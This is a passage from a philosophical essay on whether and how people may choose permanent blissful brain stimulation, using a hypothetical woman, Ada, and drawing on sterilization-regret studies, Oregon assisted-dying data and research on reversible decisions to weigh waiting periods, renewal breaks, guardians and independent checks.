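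A person can also wait without learning anything. American women with publicly funded insurance must sign a consent form at least 30 days before sterilization, and the form stresses that the operation is permanent. *Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023* (Chiang, Gariepy and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 34% of people who had read the form still thought the operation was reversible. Chiang, Gariepy and colleagues also object that the wait makes the operation harder to time, particularly for poorer patients. A clinic would do better to ask Ada to explain the procedure in her own words than to count the days since she signed.

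Leaving the last step to the person may protect them as much as the waiting period does. In 2023, Oregon doctors wrote prescriptions for 560 people, and Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act* reports that 82 of them never took the drugs and died of their illness. The state did not yet know whether another quarter had taken them. Some of the 82 may have become too ill, and others may only have wanted the reassurance of having the drugs. Still, about one person in seven got through every check and then didn't go ahead. That is a reason to let Ada start the procedure herself, on a day she picks, with nobody from the clinic in the room.

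### How often people regret a permanent choice

The best evidence about regret after a permanent choice comes from sterilization. In *Poststerilization regret* (1999), Hillis and colleagues studied 11,232 American women who had the operation between 1978 and 1987. Among women who were 30 or younger when sterilized, 20.3% expressed regret in an interview within 14 years, compared with 5.9% of those who were older. An earlier report from the same project, *Regret after decision to have a tubal sterilization* (1985), found regret in only 2.0% of women after one year and 2.7% after two, so ending the interviews then would have missed most of the regret.

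Later studies also find more regret among women sterilized young, but the size of the difference varies. Danvers and Evans (2022), in *Risk of Sterilization Regret and Age*, counted only women who had reversed the operation or definitely wanted to. By this measure, 12.6% of women sterilized between 21 and 30 regretted it, compared with 6.7% of those sterilized later. After adjusting for other differences, they found that only a woman's age at the interview predicted regret, which became less common with age, so some of the regret may pass. Chiang and colleagues found that 21.3% of sterilized women in 2022–2023 definitely or probably wanted a reversal, including 13.5% who definitely wanted one.

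A person can want a reversal without having made a mistake. *Sterilization, Infecundity, and Reproductive Autonomy in Rural, Suburban, and Urban America* notes that wanting one is associated with events people generally can't foresee, such as one relationship ending and another beginning. A woman sterilized at 28 may want a child with a new partner and still think she decided well.

Among younger women who were sterilized, Hillis and colleagues found that 6.3% of those who had never given birth regretted it, compared with 22.3% of those who had the operation within a year of having a baby. Chiang and colleagues found that childless women were much more likely than mothers to want a reversal, at least up to 2019, but this result is shaky because childless women made up less than 1% of the sterilized women in their sample for those years. The figures from Hillis and colleagues suggest that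 an unusual choice isn't necessarily a rash one, and that the months after a major life change are a bad time to decide. A clinic that took this into account wouldn't let Ada sign just after her father's funeral.

All these rates are below one third. In the invented insurance figures for Ada's case, a ban was better than no rule only if more than a third of applicants were wrong by their own standards. If mistakes about bliss were as common as regret about sterilization, then by the same figures it would be better to let people choose, preferably after a delay.

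The comparison is loose, though, because a sterilized woman can tell an interviewer that she was wrong. People in permanent bliss would express no regret even if they had chosen badly, so somebody would have to bring at least some of them back to find out how often people choose bliss by mistake.

### Renewing every two years

Suppose a clinic sells bliss in two-year terms, as in Nozick's tank, and brings each customer out at the end of a term to ask whether she wants another. The renewal probabilities below are invented for illustration.

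| Chance of renewing each time | Still in bliss after 20 renewals (40 years) | Still in bliss after 50 renewals (a century) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 95% |

The customers have the same right to leave in every row. If they are about as attached to bliss as people are to a job they like, most of them will leave within 40 years. If bliss itself raises the chance of renewing to 0.999, nearly all of them will stay as long as the equipment keeps them alive, and a contract with 50 chances to leave will have almost the same result as one with none.

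A person who promotes choice will count this as a failure whatever the explanation, since people who almost never leave make few decisions apart from the renewals. For a person who respects choice, it depends on why they stay. They may like bliss and know their own minds. A rarely used exit doesn't by itself show that something is wrong, any more than a low divorce rate shows that spouses are trapped. But it doesn't show that people want to stay, either. The woman who worked her own thalamic stimulator could have stopped turning the dial at any moment, yet she begged people to take it away.

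A renewal rate that rises over the years isn't by itself evidence of capture. Suppose half the customers have a 90% chance of renewing each time, the other half always renew, and bliss doesn't change these chances. At first, 95% of customers renew. After 20 renewals, most of the first group have left, and about 99% of the remaining customers renew. An inspector who saw only the clinic's totals could easily conclude that bliss was making people less able to leave, when the rate had risen only because the customers less likely to renew had left. To tell the difference, the inspector would need to follow individual customers over time.

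A better test is whether people leave when they have a reason to. Before going in, each customer could list the events that would make her want to come out, such as a brother's serious illness, and the clinic would have to tell her at the next break if any had happened. Suppose that something on a customer's list happens in 5% of terms, but only 0.1% of terms end with someone leaving. Then at least 98% of customers stayed when something on their list happened. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, but if almost all of them changed their minds, the break would be doing little to reconnect them with what they used to care about.

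Another test would vary the length of the break. If 99.9% of customers renewed after a day outside but only 90% after six months, craving or shock probably influenced many of the answers given after a day. If the rate stayed at 99.9% however long they were out, their answers would be more credible. Even then, bliss might have changed their values in a way that six months didn't undo, which is also the problem with a trial dose.

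### What state she should be in when asked

Asking Ada while she is in bliss whether she wants to continue is useless, because the procedure would produce her approval, and she may be unable to answer at all. If she can't answer, the clinic would already have decided the outcome when it wrote the contract's default. If the term renews unless she objects, she stays forever. If it ends unless she asks for more, she comes out after two years.

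Ada therefore has to come out of the bliss first, and this may be unpleasant. Gómez-Emilsson writes that euphoric drugs set off an opposite reaction, with long periods of low-level anxiety or depression afterwards. He thinks electrical stimulation avoids this, but he also writes that returning to the ordinary human condition after feeling "truly alive" can feel like a kind of death. On her first morning out, Ada might find ordinary life unbearable by comparison.

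Whether the break harms her depends on what we compare it with. She is much worse off than she was the day before, but she may be no worse off than she was at 40, and we don't usually think it an injury to be in the condition that everyone else is in. It seems best to treat the break as a burden and ask whether she agreed to it. If she accepted two-year terms when she could have had permanent bliss, the breaks are part of her bargain. If the law allows nothing else, they are a restriction that has to be justified by the good they do. Suppose she needs three months to recover after every two years in bliss before her answer means much. She would then spend a ninth of her time outside, or nearly four and a half years out of 40. She would lose much less than under a ban, but the loss isn't trivial, especially if she is miserable for most of that time.

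The break can also put pressure on her. If the clinic takes away her bliss and offers to restore it as soon as she signs, she might sign on the first day just to stop the discomfort the clinic has caused. The clinic could remove much of this pressure by making the break last three months whatever she says and counting only her answer at the end, so that agreeing early would gain her nothing. Doctors could treat her withdrawal during the break, as long as they didn't give her a small dose of bliss.

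Someone who wanted Ada to stay out could also sway her by filling her three months with parties and visits from old friends, and she would decide on the basis of a life that she wasn't going to have. More often, though, her life outside will have got worse while she was away. After ten terms her friends have moved, and her job and her place in the choir have gone. When she decides whether to renew, she is choosing between bliss and very little. So a way back has to include somewhere to live and some money to live on, perhaps from a fund that the clinic can't touch, or her right to leave will be worth less with every term she spends inside.

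Gómez-Emilsson would avoid much of the problem by changing the kind of bliss. In the wireheading he recommends, no one feels compelled to stay in one state for long, because feeling one kind of euphoria temporarily dulls it and makes another kind easier to reach. His imaginary couple, Leona and Link, are full of energy in the morning, creative in the afternoon and deeply relaxed at night. They work, see friends and report having more agency than before. The traits he wants such people to have include the ability to get out of loops of thought or feeling and protection against mind control.

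Leona and Link could be asked about their future at any time, without anyone having to withdraw anything. Many people who now want permanent bliss might prefer this life if it were available, and a person who promotes choice would have good reason to develop it. But it is only a sketch, and Gómez-Emilsson himself says it would take billions of dollars of research. It also isn't what Ada wants if she is tired of making decisions, and offering her Leona's life is a good way to find out whether she is. If she still prefers permanent bliss, we still have to decide whether anyone may refuse her.

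### Exits, guardians and independent checks

An exit that is always open would protect Ada against a fault, such as a procedure that produces pain, because she could stop the current by saying a word or pressing a button. It is poor protection against the bliss itself, because using it takes a decision, and the state she asked for leaves her unable to make one. Gómez-Emilsson warns that even in a milder state, intense euphoria can make the present so vivid that it eclipses every other interest. An exit that she can use only while she is in bliss may therefore protect her less than a mandatory break every two years.

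A guardian could act for Ada when she can't. The guardian would visit, check that she was enjoying herself and not merely craving the current, and bring her out if something on her list had happened. Neither a clinic employee nor her brother, who never wanted her to go in, would be suitable. The guardian would also need written instructions from Ada, because a guardian who judged for themselves what was best for her might wake her for reasons she had rejected at 40.

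A guardian can wake Ada needlessly or miss a serious fault, and reducing the risk of one mistake raises the risk of the other. Suppose a guardian has a 1% chance each year of waking her needlessly, and misses 20% of serious faults. Over 40 years, the chance of at least one needless waking is 33%. If two guardians had to agree, they would almost never wake her needlessly, but they would miss 36% of serious faults if they judged independently. If either could act alone, they would miss only 4%, but the chance of a needless waking would rise to 55%. Ada can go back after the unpleasant break of a needless waking, whereas she could lose decades to a missed fault. It therefore makes sense to let either guardian order a break, and to let Ada decide whether to go back.

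The checks before she goes in need the same independence. A provider that earns money from each signature shouldn't also judge whether it is valid. For assisted dying, Canada requires two practitioners who are independent of each other to confirm that a patient is eligible, and when death isn't near, one of them must have expertise in the patient's condition. This protects patients from a single doctor who is careless or has a stake in the decision.

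Checking customers' requests fails as a safeguard if the offerer can choose the checkers. If each checker would approve an unsound request one time in five, an offerer that could take a customer to ten of them would have an 89% chance of getting at least one approval. A public body should therefore assign the checkers and keep a record of earlier refusals. Checkers will also become too strict if newspapers blame them for every customer who should not have gone in and nobody hears about the people they wrongly turned away.

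Checks can also become a formality. Oregon Right to Life complains that doctors referred only two patients for psychological or psychiatric evaluation in 2025. As with the unused exit, the low number could mean either that only two patients gave their doctors any reason for doubt or that the doctors weren't looking very hard. Evaluating a random sample of the other patients would show how many problems the doctors had missed.

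### Whether people are happier with a way back

People like to keep their options open, but doing so may not make them happier. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, taught Harvard students to take and print photographs, then asked each of them to keep one of two prints and give up the other. Some could swap during the next few days, while others had to make a final choice. The students who couldn't swap grew fonder of their print than those who could. Other students, asked to predict how they would feel, expected that being able to swap would make no difference.

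Gilbert and Ebert ran another experiment with art posters, in which they told students only after they had chosen whether they could exchange them, so that knowing a choice was final couldn't make anyone choose more carefully. Again, only those with a final choice came to like their poster more. Gilbert and Ebert argue that people find ways to like what they can't change, while those who can still change it keep looking for faults. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), a review, reports that other research also finds less satisfaction and more regret after reversible decisions. Yet when Gilbert and Ebert described the poster experiment to 89 other students, 66.3% said they would rather be in the group that could exchange.

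The photography experiment compared only 25 students, and choosing a poster has low stakes. The results also have little bearing on how Ada would feel in bliss, where she wouldn't need to talk herself into being satisfied. Only one of the students who could swap a photograph wanted to, so people may leave an exit unused simply because they chose what they liked.

The findings may matter more for the people who stay in ordinary life. If bliss is always on offer, they are all like the students who could still swap. Tom can refuse on Monday, but the offer will still be there on Tuesday, and after a bad week he may start comparing his life with it. A standing offer could therefore make ordinary life a little less satisfying even for people who never accept. This is a guess based on studies of photographs and posters, but if it is right, counting people's options would miss this harm.

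Giving everyone a single chance to accept would remove that problem, but it would make people decide for good before they knew enough. Letting them shut out the offer for themselves would be better. Gamblers can already do something like this by asking casinos or betting sites to turn them away for a set period, even if they later ask to come back. Tom could bar himself from every clinic in such a scheme for five years at a time. If he competently changed his mind in the second year, the bar would override him, as a Ulysses contract would, but only until the five years ended rather than for the rest of his life. He could still get around the bar by finding one clinic that hadn't joined the scheme, just as a gambler who has barred himself from every casino in town can drive to one elsewhere.
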